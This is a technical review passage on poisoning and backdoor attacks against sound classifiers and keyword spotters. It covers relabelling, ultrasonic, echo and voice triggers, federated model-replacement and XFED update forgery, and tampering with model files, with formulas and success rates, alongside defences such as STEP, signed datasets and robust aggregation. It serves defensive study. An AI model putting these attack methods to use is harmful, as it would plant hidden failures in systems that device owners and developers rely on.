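Total accuracy also did not fall as expected. The success rates fit a test set with 39 trucks, about 15 percent of all truck clips, which suggests roughly 1,440 test clips. Misclassifying 37 trucks that the clean model got right would lower accuracy by 2.6 points, yet accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent with 48 changed labels. Dahme attributes this to variation between training runs. The poisoned model may instead have classified more cars correctly because it predicted "car" more often. Or the clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for buses or trams, in which case the attack only replaced one wrong label with another for those trucks and did less harm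 than the 95.7 percent success rate suggests.

It is also odd that changing 48 labels was enough, because the other 134 training trucks, nearly three-quarters of the total, kept their correct label. A model that could tell trucks from cars should have kept classifying trucks correctly. The collapse suggests that this network barely separated the two.

The accuracy bound holds despite these problems. A classifier can fail completely on a rare class while its total accuracy hardly changes, which matters for detectors of gunshots or breaking glass. The success rate is much weaker evidence because it comes from one small network and apparently 39 test trucks, and none of the other studies discussed here repeats the experiment. The attacker also changed a quarter of the training trucks, which is not apparent from the headline rate of 0.5 percent.

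Dahme then tried to add a backdoor by stamping a bright square, 12 by 12 pixels, on the spectrograms of the 48 relabelled trucks. The model labelled 94.87 percent of test trucks as cars with or without the square, so the trigger added nothing to the effect of the changed labels. Such a square would also be hard to use against a device, since an attacker with a loudspeaker cannot edit the spectrogram directly. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) raises this difficulty about this kind of trigger in general.

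### Altered recordings with correct labels

An attacker can poison training data without changing its labels. Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *VENOMAVE*, attacked a system that recognises sequences of spoken digits, a task closer to keyword spotting than to full transcription. They wanted the trained system to recognise one chosen recording, of "eight" for instance, as "nine". They left that recording unchanged and altered short stretches of genuine training recordings of "nine".

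The method exploits the last layer of the network, which is linear. Every earlier layer serves to turn a short frame of sound into a list of numbers, its features. If the last layer prefers "nine" to "eight" at each of several points in feature space, it must also prefer "nine" at their average. The attacker therefore alters frames of "nine" until their average lands on the chosen frame of "eight":

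$$\min_{\{x^{(p)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\big\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau) - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Phi^{(m)}(x^{(p)})\big\|^2}{\big\|\Phi^{(m)}(x_\tau)\big\|^2}$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the frame of "eight", $x^{(p)}$ are the $P$ altered frames of "nine", and $\Phi^{(m)}$ gives the features computed by the attacker's $m$-th network. The developer's network will have different weights, so the attacker averages over several networks and retrains them from scratch in each round. This is the same idea as computing an adversarial perturbation against an ensemble. The team repeated the process for every frame of the word.

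With eight such networks, the attack worked on 26 of 30 chosen recordings. The altered frames totaled 25 seconds, or 0.17 percent of the training audio, but were spread over about 390 of the 8,623 recordings (4.5 percent). Clean accuracy fell from 98.8 to 97.8 percent. The attack still succeeded 80 to 87 percent of the time when the developer used a different network design and other training speakers.

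On Speech Commands, the team reports that 80 percent of its 15 attempts succeeded, but its individual results list only 11 successes, or 73 percent. The altered audio made up 0.14 percent of the total and was spread over about 1,400 clips on average.

A developer who listened to the poisoned files would hear little wrong with most of them. When 23 people transcribed a sample, they wrote the original digits for 87 percent of the files. Aghakhani and colleagues accept that the rest are not "clean-label". Limiting the noise to what people can barely hear reduced the attack's success rate, to 43 percent at one setting.

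The attack affects one recording, so an attacker targeting a smart speaker would have to play that recording to it. In three simulated rooms, this worked 33 to 73 percent of the time, and less often where echoes lasted longer.

### Triggers from ultrasound to voices

A backdoor works on any recording that contains the trigger, so the attacker needs a sound that the microphone picks up and nobody nearby finds suspicious. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, which is too high for people to hear. In their main tests, they added it to at most 80 training clips from the Speech Commands dataset and relabelled those clips "on" or "off". Long tones often needed only 20 poisoned clips for near-perfect success, while a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of a word needed about 200. Splitting a short tone into five pieces spread across the clip also helped, because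 the pieces affected more time frames of the input.

They then put a poisoned model on an Android phone and played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home-cinema speakers. The tone set off the backdoor only when nobody was speaking, because speech drowned it out. The cinema speakers set it off more than 80 percent of the time from up to a metre away, but the laptop did so only from right beside the phone.

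The ultrasonic trigger fails on most keyword spotters because they sample audio too slowly to record it. A device needs more than 42,000 samples a second to record a 21 kHz tone. Speech Commands clips have 16,000, so the researchers had to convert every clip to a higher rate before poisoning any.

Audible triggers avoid this problem if they resemble ordinary sounds. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes triggers made by Shi and colleagues in 2022, which last less than a second and imitate birdsong or footsteps. They were trained to work at any position in the clip, so the attacker does not have to time the sound to a spoken word. Some networks make this easier by averaging their features over the whole clip before the final layer, which discards most of the information about when a sound occurred. However, Shi and colleagues optimised the trigger and the model together, so their attacker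 must control the training. *FlowMur* (2023) presents a trigger that also works at different positions and is designed for an attacker with limited knowledge of the victim's system.

*Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses a room's echo as the trigger, although echoes weaken other triggers. The attacker learns the room's size, its wall materials and the device's position, and simulates the echo with a generative model. The attacker then adds this echo to some training recordings of one class and changes their labels. Later, the attacker speaks normally in the room, and the room's real echo acts as the trigger. In five rooms, the attack succeeded more than 92 percent of the time on speech commands and 97 percent on speaker recognition, even more than five metres from the microphone.

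This attack needs no loudspeaker and no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must know the target room before the developer trains the model, and the furniture must stay roughly where it was. It is therefore better suited to targeting one office than every buyer of a product.

In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) hid a frequency pattern under background noise. The attack worked more than 98 percent of the time on digital files and 81 percent of the time when the audio was played through the air.

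The newest triggers change the voice. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) converts part of a spoken word to another person's timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch. A pretrained speech model turns each frame of the recording into a list of numbers, and a clustering step groups similar frames. The method replaces one group with the closest matches from the other speaker's recordings and turns the result back into sound. Each timbre has its own target word, so one model can hold several backdoors.

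Training several backdoors at once usually harms ordinary accuracy, because the weight changes that strengthen a backdoor may weaken normal recognition. The team removes the conflicting part of each change:

$$\tilde{b}_k = b_k - \min\Big(0,\; \frac{\langle b_k, a\rangle}{\langle a, a\rangle}\Big)\, a$$

Here $a$ is the gradient for ordinary keyword recognition, $b_k$ is the gradient for backdoor $k$, and the angle brackets multiply two gradients entry by entry and sum the products. If the two gradients do not conflict, the minimum is zero and $b_k$ does not change. Otherwise, the step removes the part of $b_k$ that points against $a$. The team planted three backdoors this way, then three more by fine-tuning (further training) with about 250 poisoned clips each.

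This attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data, which fits someone who publishes a ready-made model better than a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker also has to run the speech through the voice-conversion program before it reaches the classifier, so a visitor speaking live in someone's house could not trigger it.

The table compares four triggers on speech commands. The figures for the sub-second trigger come from tests by Huang and colleagues, who reproduced it on their own dataset of 65,000 clips.

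| Trigger | Poisoned training clips | Attack success rate (share of triggered clips) | Clean accuracy | Defences it got past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | at most 80 (0.21 to 0.59%) in the main tests | over 99% at the best settings | 0.1 points higher to 1.6 lower (convolutional networks) | none tested |
| Sub-second sound at any position | 500 to 600 (0.8 to 0.9%) | 94.8 to 96.5% | not given | none tested |
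| Room echo | 10% in a pilot test | over 92% | less than 3 points lower | human listeners, checks for live speech |
| Three voice timbres | 900 to 1,350 (1.4 to 2.1%) | 98.2 to 99.7% | not given | two detectors, frequency filters |

An older trigger that converts the whole voice reached 97 to 99 percent with 300 to 400 clips, about as good as one partial timbre change. So the newer method's main advantage is that it can hide several backdoors together.

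### Checking the data before training

A table of errors by class would have exposed the truck attack, since the model classified about 37 of 39 trucks as cars. The developer needs a test set with trustworthy labels, because a dishonest annotator who also labels the test trucks "car" makes the model look correct. Error rates for small classes are also noisy. With 39 trucks, each truck changes the error rate by 2.6 percentage points. The table does not help against the digit attack, which makes the system misclassify a single recording, or against a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test set.

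Dahme's proposed defence protects the labels and recordings directly. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. For each clip, the developer computes

$$\ell_i = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i^{\text{wav}} \,\|\, h_i^{\text{feat}}\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the label, $h_i^{\text{wav}}$ and $h_i^{\text{feat}}$ are the hashes of the recording and its spectrogram, and $\|$ joins the pieces together. The developer then hashes these codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. A digital signature on that last code covers the whole dataset. If somebody changes one label, the last code no longer matches and the training program stops. Checking a single clip among 9,600 takes only about 14 hashes.

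All this happens on the developer's computers and adds no work for the device. It also covers all three attacks, provided they happen after the signing. A signature proves only that nobody has changed the data since then, not that the data were right when signed. An annotation company that mislabels trucks will sign its own wrong labels, and a stranger who contributes poisoned clips to a crowdsourced collection does so before anyone hashes them. Dahme's list of attackers includes a compromised annotation company, and to guard against one the developer still needs an independent check of some labels.

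### Catching triggers while the device runs

A device can check each clip for triggers. STRIP, a method first built for images, mixes the clip with several other recordings. An ordinary clip's label should change as the mixture hides the word, so a label that stays the same suggests a trigger. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the label changes under mild echo, noise or a small change of speed, which should not affect an ordinary clip's label but may break a trigger that depends on fine detail. It compares the results of both tests with those for clean clips, using only the model's labels.

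The team tested seven backdoors on a model that recognises speakers, poisoning 20 percent of the training data for each. In the table, detection is the chance that the detector gives a triggered clip a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

| Trigger | Attack success | Loss of clean accuracy | STRIP detection | STEP detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 99.2% | 0.52 points | 99.97% | 99.97% |
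| Environmental sound | 100% | 0.52 points | 100% | 99.85% |
| High-frequency tone | 100% | 0.99 points | 99.97% | 100% |
| Raised pitch | 95.8% | 1.05 points | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Changed sound style | 97.0% | 0.58 points | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Room echo | 97.9% | 0.27 points | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 100% | 0.76 points | 76.6% | 97.7% |

STRIP is good at detecting triggers that are sounds added to the speech, but much worse at detecting triggers that change the speech itself, because those changes do not survive mixing. Two other detectors did no better than guessing. One makes the clip louder and checks whether the label stays the same, but many audio models adjust every clip to the same volume, which undoes the increase. The other replaces short segments with noise of the same loudness, which cannot remove a trigger that covers the whole clip.

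STEP was less accurate on some command models. Its equal error rate was 4.4 percent for a speaker-style network trained on Speech Commands, but 10.6 percent for a convolutional network and 11.7 percent for a recurrent one. On the latter two, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector misses about one in ten triggered clips and rejects about one in ten genuine commands, which few smart speaker owners would tolerate. Changing the threshold to reject fewer genuine commands would make it miss more triggers.

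Each check also takes 26 extra runs of the model. On a keyword spotter as fast as Samsung's, that is about 260 milliseconds, twice the time between decisions. Running the check only when the device detects a keyword would save time but, as with purification, would miss a trigger that hides an alarm. The poisoning rate of 20 percent was also unusually high, and a backdoor planted with 0.5 percent of the data may respond differently to the distortions. However, Wang and colleagues played three of the triggers through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones, and STEP caught every clip on which the attack succeeded.

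Filters that need less computation work against particular triggers. A low-pass filter removes ultrasound, and *You Are the Trigger* reports that voice activity detection, which discards audio without speech, weakened a trigger made of environmental sound in a full transcription system. Neither helps when the trigger is part of the voice. Huang and colleagues removed high frequencies, removed low frequencies and added babble noise, and their timbre triggers still worked about 95 percent of the time when all three were applied together.

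### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Pruning as a defence removes units of the network that stay inactive on clean recordings, on the theory that those units carry the backdoor. Pruning weights to shrink a model is a different use of the method, although a developer might hope to get both benefits at once. Against the timbre backdoors, pruning reduced attack success only when it also reduced clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their trigger, which runs through the whole signal and uses the same units as ordinary speech. A small keyword spotter probably has even fewer idle units to remove.

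They also tested two statistical methods for detecting poisoned clips. STRIP could not separate triggered clips from clean ones. The spectral signatures method, which looks for training clips whose internal features are unusual for their label, gave poisoned clips only slightly higher scores in a test on 100 clips.

Fine-tuning on clean data worked better. The team retrained two poisoned models on 10 percent of the clean clips, and the attack's success rate fell steadily but was still above 45 percent at the end. They describe the attack as largely withstanding the defence, although its success rate had been 98 to 99 percent before. An attacker who can try the trigger twice would still usually get through. The developer retrains the model once, before shipping, so the device runs no slower, but the developer needs recordings that the attacker never touched.

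## Poisoned model updates

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor only if the developer has recordings that no attacker has tampered with. In federated learning the developer may have very few of these, because the recordings stay on the devices, where the developer can't check the labels or listen for a trigger.

An attacker can corrupt an update by feeding bad recordings to a device and letting it train normally, or by taking over the device and writing the update directly. The first method may not require a break-in, since the owner of a smart speaker can play altered sounds to it. But normal training limits what an update can contain. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No recording can make that gradient 5, but an attacker who writes the update can set it to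 any value.

### One update that replaces the model

Suppose 100 equally weighted devices take part in a round. G is the current shared model, and X is the model the attacker wants, such as a keyword spotter with a backdoor. If the attacker's device returns X, averaging dilutes the change a hundredfold. The attacker therefore sends G + 100(X − G). If each honest device $i$ returns G plus a small change $d_i$, the server computes

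$$\frac{1}{100}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{99}(G+d_i) + G + 100(X-G)\Big] = X + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{99} d_i.$$

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the global model G and 0.50 in the attacker's model X, and the server averages the weights from 100 devices, one of which the attacker controls. If the other 99 devices return 0.21 and the attacker sends 30.20, the average is about 0.51. If the attacker sends 0.50 instead, the average is about 0.213.

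Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the model replacement attack in 2019. Mai (2024) notes in *Federated Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition* that it works best when the shared model has nearly finished training, because the honest devices' changes are then small. The 2019 tests used image classification and next-word prediction. In the image models, the backdoor faded in later rounds and then partly returned. It lasted in the word models because the other devices rarely changed the weights for the attacker's trigger words. A keyword spotter uses most of its weights for every word, so a backdoor in one would probably behave more like those in the image models.

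The forged update is 100 times as large as the change the attacker wants, so a server that inspects updates can easily spot it. Some servers cannot inspect individual updates because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine industrial platforms, four of which support secure aggregation.

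Limiting the size of updates makes model replacement much slower. Suppose the server averages updates from 100 devices, honest updates have a length of about 1, and the server shrinks any update longer than 2 to that length. If the attacker's model X is at a distance of 10 from the global model G, the replacement update has a length of 1,000. After shrinking, it moves the average only 0.02 towards X. With one hostile device in every round, the attacker would need 500 rounds to reach X, even if the honest devices never pulled the model back. With ten, the attacker would need 50 rounds.

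Few attackers can take part that often. If the server picks its 100 devices at random from 100,000, a particular device takes part about once in 1,000 rounds, so 500 appearances would take about half a million rounds. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for a common experimental design in which the server picks ten of 100 devices each round. The chance that it picks a particular device in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. To have at least four hostile devices in 99 percent of rounds, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

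Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a device can also lie about how much data it has. If one of the 100 devices reports ten times as many clips as each other device, its weight in the average rises from 1 to 9.2 percent, and the multiplier it needs to replace the global model falls from 100 to about 11.

### Updates that look ordinary

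When the server discards unusual updates, attackers have to keep theirs within the range of honest ones. Suppose honest devices change one weight by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A hostile device can report 0.014 without standing out, since about one honest device in six would report at least that much if the changes follow a bell curve. One such shift has little effect, but a small keyword spotter has about 27,000 weights, and the shifts add up over many weights and rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe this attack, known as "Little Is Enough", and a stronger one that searches for the largest shift that still passes the server's rule.

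Both attacks need an estimate of the average honest update, and the first also needs the spread of honest updates. Hostile devices usually get these estimates by training honestly on their own data and pooling the results. They then all send the same or nearly the same forged update, so they have to communicate in every round, which a firewall may detect.

In April 2026 Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, presented an attack that needs no communication. Each hostile device trains honestly to get a result $\phi^b$, then sends

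$$\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\frac{\phi^b}{\|\phi^b\|_2}, \qquad \mu = \|\mathrm{med} + \lambda\,\mathrm{mad}\|_2.$$

The subtraction shifts the result by a distance μ in the opposite direction to $\phi^b$. The device cannot see other devices' updates, so it uses the shared models it has received to estimate a safe distance. For each weight, it lists the changes from one round to the next and computes med + λ·mad, where med is the median of the list and mad is the median distance of its entries from med. The attacker sets λ, which was 4 in the main tests. If a weight changed by 0.010, 0.012, 0.008, 0.030 and 0.011, then med is 0.011, mad is 0.001, and the value for that weight is 0.015. The large change of 0.030 hardly affects it. The method assumes that late in training, the distance between two honest updates is similar to the distance the shared model moves in a round.

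With 20 percent of devices hostile, the XFED attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by between 7 and 81 percentage points, depending on the server's rule for combining updates. In a larger simulation with 50,000 devices, 500 of which took part in each round, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 71 to about 10 percent. With 5 percent of devices hostile, the attack defeated five of the defences on digits. The six datasets cover images, shopping records and motion sensors, but not sound.

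Other attackers send updates close to the limit of what the server accepts. In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues start from such an update, flip the signs of some of its values, and repeat this over many rounds so that the shared model drifts. They, too, tested their attack only on images.

### Federated attacks on sound

Mai's thesis comes closest to testing poisoned updates on keyword spotting. Mai simulated 40 devices training on Speech Commands for 20 rounds, and the model reached about 85 percent accuracy without an attack. When the devices included one with all its labels changed at random, accuracy fell from 79 to below 23 percent in a single round. With 80 percent of the labels changed, it fell from 81 to below 71 percent. The model recovered quickly in later rounds.

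The larger drop is hard to explain. One device in 40 would have only 2.5 percent of the weight in the average, and this device did not scale up its update. Either the server picked very few devices per round or several of them were hostile, but Mai does not clearly state either number. Mai also poisoned clips with a raised-pitch trigger, which lowered accuracy by at most two points. The thesis does not report how often the trigger produced the attacker's label, so despite its title it gives little evidence about backdoors.

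*Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a backdoor that needs no trigger sound. A hostile device picks a few units near the network's output and a value, such as 0.5, that they rarely take. In every third round of training, it sets the units to that value and trains the network to output the attacker's chosen speaker. The finished model then identifies the speaker as that person whenever a voice happens to produce the value in those units.

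The attack success rate was 100 percent, but it was measured only on recordings that triggered the backdoor. These made up 0.13 to 0.85 percent of all recordings, and the attacker cannot choose which. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 12 to 57 percent chance of getting in. The attempts probably aren't independent, since one person's voice tends to produce similar values each time. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.9 and 99.8 percent.

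The server picked 10 of 3,000 devices per round, and the researchers ensured that one of the ten was always hostile. With random selection, a single hostile device would take part about once in 300 rounds, and an attacker would need about 300 devices, a tenth of the total, to average one per round. The researchers also tested rounds with five hostile devices, and then with all ten hostile.

Hostile devices can also perturb their training recordings and leave the labels correct. *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) tests this attack on radio-signal classifiers, which resemble sound classifiers. Three of ten devices joined the attack after training round 25 and perturbed each signal with a one-step gradient method similar to FGSM. The paper reports that even one hostile device and a weak perturbation can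 do serious damage, and that the damage grows in proportion to the number of hostile devices.

The hostile devices train on perturbed clips with correct labels, as adversarial training does. Adversarial training makes a network more robust, but the hostile devices use only perturbed clips, so their models fit the perturbations and become worse at classifying ordinary signals. Sallo and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy on clean clips when they trained sound classifiers only on attacked clips.

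*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (2023), by the same group, compares several ways of corrupting the signals, again with ten devices. At high power and with similar data on each device, PGD lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points more than changing labels did, 25 more than random noise and 8 more than FGSM.

Peechara and Sahay (2025) repeated the experiment with sound in *REVERB-FL*. They used ten devices for spoken digits and eight for UrbanSound8K, and made half of them hostile. The server picked about 60 percent of the devices each round, and the hostile ones perturbed their spectrograms by up to 0.02. The table shows the final accuracy on unaltered test clips with plain averaging and no defence. In the "mixed" column, each hostile device chose one of the three methods at random every round.

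| Training data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Random noise | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, similar on each device | 94.4% | 84.9% | 85.1% | 94.5% | 12.7% |
| Spoken digits, non-IID | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Urban sounds, similar on each device | 70.8% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 63.4% | 58.4% |
| Urban sounds, non-IID | 67.2% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 60.1% | 61.3% |

On urban sounds, the gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, which is clear but modest damage for an attacker who controls half the devices. The digit results are less reliable. The 12.7 percent accuracy is close to guessing among ten digits, but none of the three methods alone lowered accuracy below 84.9 percent, so one training run may have collapsed. In a separate test, repeated on ten splits of the data, accuracy on non-IID digits under FGSM averaged 79.9 percent, compared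 with 94.2 percent in the table. Peechara and Sahay conclude that non-IID data amplify the damage, but in the table the digit model lost less accuracy when the data were non-IID.

A real device might also be too slow for this attack. PGD with 50 steps makes local training take about 51 times as long, and servers usually drop devices that miss a round's deadline, as Chen and colleagues point out. An attacker could avoid this by copying the training program to a faster computer.

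### How many devices an attacker can hold

In the main tests of these audio and radio studies, hostile devices made up 10 to 50 percent of participating devices, except in Mai's study, where the figure is unclear. One extra test of the speaker-recognition backdoor went up to 100 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, estimate that real attackers could control at most about 0.1 percent of devices if they only corrupt recordings, and about 0.01 percent if they write the updates.

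Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 percent of them. The attacker would have to buy and unlock phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of infected ones, then hide from security software and keep up with frequent changes to the training program. Anyone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords. An attacker who controlled 10 percent or more of the phones would more plausibly be an insider at the app's developer, who could probably control the server too.

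The estimates also mean that few rounds include an attacker. If 50 devices take part in each round and 0.1 percent of all devices are hostile, a hostile device takes part about once every 20 rounds. If 0.01 percent are hostile, this happens about once every 200 rounds.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested plain averaging at these levels. Corrupted data on 0.1 percent of devices lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4 to 81.4 percent. Forged updates from 0.01 percent of devices lowered it to 73.4 percent. In their largest simulation, with 34,000 devices, 0.01 percent is only three devices. They call plain averaging "highly robust", but elsewhere they describe a fall from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent as significant for a product. The ten-point loss is consistent with the replacement arithmetic, since plain averaging sets no limit on the size of an update. With simple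 defences, attacks from even 1 percent of devices had almost no effect in most of their settings.

Mouri and colleagues disagree that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware could infect many phones through a malicious app or a compromised software update, and that the infected phones would no longer need to coordinate. Their results start at 1 percent of devices and are strongest at 5 percent and above, so they do not contradict the measurements at 0.01 percent. The disagreement is about whether malware can reach that many participants, and *XFED* gives no evidence that anyone has done this in federated learning. Chen and colleagues' position is closer to that of Shejwalkar and colleagues. They tested earlier attacks on images, text and tables with random selection and uneven hardware, and found that several stopped working or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy.

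The share of devices an attacker can control also depends on the number of customers. To control 20 percent of a system with 10,000 honest smart speakers, an attacker would need to add 2,500 more, which would cost $62,500 at $25 each. That is expensive for a prankster but affordable for a competitor or a government. The low estimates of the attacker's share therefore suit phones better than a small maker's doorbells.

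Some attackers may not need to buy devices at all. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, separate studies in which the attacker takes over less than 1 percent of real devices from studies in which the attacker adds more than 10 percent of fake ones. One computer can run many fake phones in emulators. In a simple version of the attack, every fake device sends

$$\lambda(\theta' - \theta^t),$$

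where $\theta^t$ is the current shared model, $\theta'$ is a randomly generated model that does little better than guessing, and λ is a large multiplier. This is model replacement with a useless X, repeated in every round.

Mozaffari and colleagues expect Gboard and Siri to block large numbers of fake devices, but consider apps built on other companies' federated learning software more vulnerable. They also describe a hybrid attacker who takes over a few cameras or routers, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to make updates from many fake devices more convincing. Convincing speech data would cost little; Mai generated 70,695 synthetic spoken commands with a commercial service for less than two dollars.

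A smart speaker can prove to the server that it is genuine if the manufacturer stores a secret key in protected hardware on the device. A cheap sensor without such hardware has no reliable way to do this, so fake devices are probably a greater threat to the smallest audio products than the studies of phones imply.

### Keyword spotters trained on customers' phones

Google has described the clearest case of a keyword spotter trained with federated learning for a product. In *Production Federated Keyword Spotting via Distillation, Filtering, and Joint Federated-Centralized Training* (2022), Andrew Hard and colleagues report that they trained the model on users' devices and that it performed significantly better than its predecessor in live tests on phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues also list Gboard's next-word prediction and Siri's speech recognition as products of federated learning, but neither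 is a keyword spotter.

Google's design would make some of these attacks harder. Phone users do not label their recordings, so another model labelled them, and the training program used signals from users' behaviour to filter out doubtful labels. An attacker who only played sounds to a phone therefore could not label "stop" as "go". The team also trained on data held centrally, which should move the shared model back towards correct answers. An attacker who writes the update directly bypasses the labels and the filter, but not the central training.

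The companies that sell federated learning software do little to help smaller developers defend against poisoning. Chen and colleagues found no stated protection against it for seven of the nine industrial platforms.

### Tampering with the model file

Besides sending poisoned updates to the server, an attacker can alter the model file as it travels from the developer to the device, or the copy inside an app. Changing one file is enough, because the change isn't averaged with other updates and doesn't need to be repeated over several rounds.

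*DeepPayload* (2021) showed how to do this without the training data or the developer's source code. The attack extracts the compiled network from an Android app and adds a small second network that recognises a trigger, followed by a few ordinary mathematical operations that act as a switch. In simplified form, the altered model outputs

$$y' = (1-m)\,y + m\,t,$$

where $y$ is the original output, $t$ is the output the attacker wants, and $m$ is 1 when the second network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker then rebuilds the app with the new file inside. Because the original weights do not change, ordinary inputs get almost the same answers as before.

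On five image models, with test images from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the extra network added less than 2 milliseconds. The team also found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play. The work is five years old and used pictures, but the switch does not depend on images. In a sound classifier, the extra network could detect a chime if the device had enough memory.

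Digital signatures block the simplest versions of this attack. The developer hashes the model file and signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before using the file. An attacker who changes even one weight in the file on a shared network or download server cannot produce a new valid signature. Android also refuses to install an update signed with a different key from the installed app. But a user can still install a rebuilt app, signed with the attacker's own key, as a new app from an unofficial store. If the app downloads its model after installation, the app's signature does not cover the model file, so the developer has to sign it separately.

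Secure start-up extends the check to a device's own storage. The chip holds a public key, or its hash, in memory that nobody can rewrite. It uses this to verify the first program that runs, which verifies the next one, and so on. If the checks include the model, they stop an attacker who opens a street sensor and replaces the contents of its flash memory. On some devices, the model is stored on a separate memory chip that only the main program reads, so the developer must make that program verify the model.

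Signature checks on model updates fail if the attacker steals the private key or controls the computer that builds the file, since the altered model then gets a valid signature. They also accept an old version with a known weakness unless the device keeps a version counter that blocks rollbacks. A fault in the running software can let an attacker change the weights in memory after the check. Signing also does not stop a buyer from copying the model for white-box attacks. If a backdoor entered through the training data or the averaged updates, the developer signs it along with the rest of the model.

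## Robust aggregation and repair at the server

The server combines the devices' updates before anyone signs the result, so it is the last place where a developer can keep a poisoned update out of the shared model. Plain averaging cannot do this, because one forged update can replace the whole model. Robust aggregation is any rule for combining updates that limits the influence of a few corrupted ones. Some rules only compare the updates with each other, while others compare them with an update that the server computes from its own clean recordings. The server can also use these recordings to repair the model afterwards.

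### Five devices and one weight

Suppose five street sensors each send the server an update to the same model weight. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth, which belongs to an attacker, sends 50. The average is 54/5 = 10.8, about ten times the honest values.

The median rule sorts the values for each weight and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $c$ = 1 drops 0.9 and 50, which leaves (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.03.

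Krum compares whole updates instead of single weights. If $n$ devices take part and the developer expects $f$ hostile ones, the server adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set $N_i$, and keeps only the update with the smallest total:

$$k^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

With $n$ = 5 and $f$ = 1, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The score is 0.01 for either update of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 or 1.1, and about 4,792 for 50, so Krum returns 1.0 and discards the other four updates. The Multi-Krum variant averages the $n-f$ best updates instead.

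Norm clipping, the size limit described in the previous section, shrinks large updates instead of discarding them. With a limit of 2, the 50 becomes 2 and the average is 1.2.

Now suppose the fifth sensor is honest and is the only one within earshot of gunfire. Its recordings produce a change of 3.0.

| Rule | Fifth update is 50 | Fifth update is 3.0 | Hostile devices needed to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
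| Average | 10.8 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Trimmed mean, $c$ = 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2 of 5 |
| Krum, $f$ = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Norm clipping at 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no fixed number |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum return the same results for the honest sensor as for the attacker, so the shared model learns nothing from the gunshots. Clipping at 2 keeps a little of the honest change. A limit of 4 would keep all of it, giving an average of 1.4, but would also let the attacker move the average to 1.6.

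A developer could easily overlook this loss because total accuracy hardly changes when a classifier fails on a rare sound, as the poisoned truck recordings showed. Here the defence itself causes the failure. *FedDLAD* calls the problem "benign exclusion" and pairs it with the opposite error, in which the server mistakes hostile devices for trustworthy ones.

### How many hostile devices each rule survives

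Model replacement shows that one hostile device can break an average. The median is robust as long as hostile devices are in the minority. The trimmed mean is robust until the hostile values on one side outnumber the $c$ values the server drops there. If two of the five sensors send 50, the median is still 1.0, but the trimmed mean with $c$ = 1 rises to (1.0 + 1.0 + 50)/3 = 17.3. Krum fails when hostile devices send enough identical copies to be each other's nearest neighbours, because the distances between them are then zero. Its proof requires $n$ to exceed $2f+2$, so it allows at most three hostile devices out of ten.

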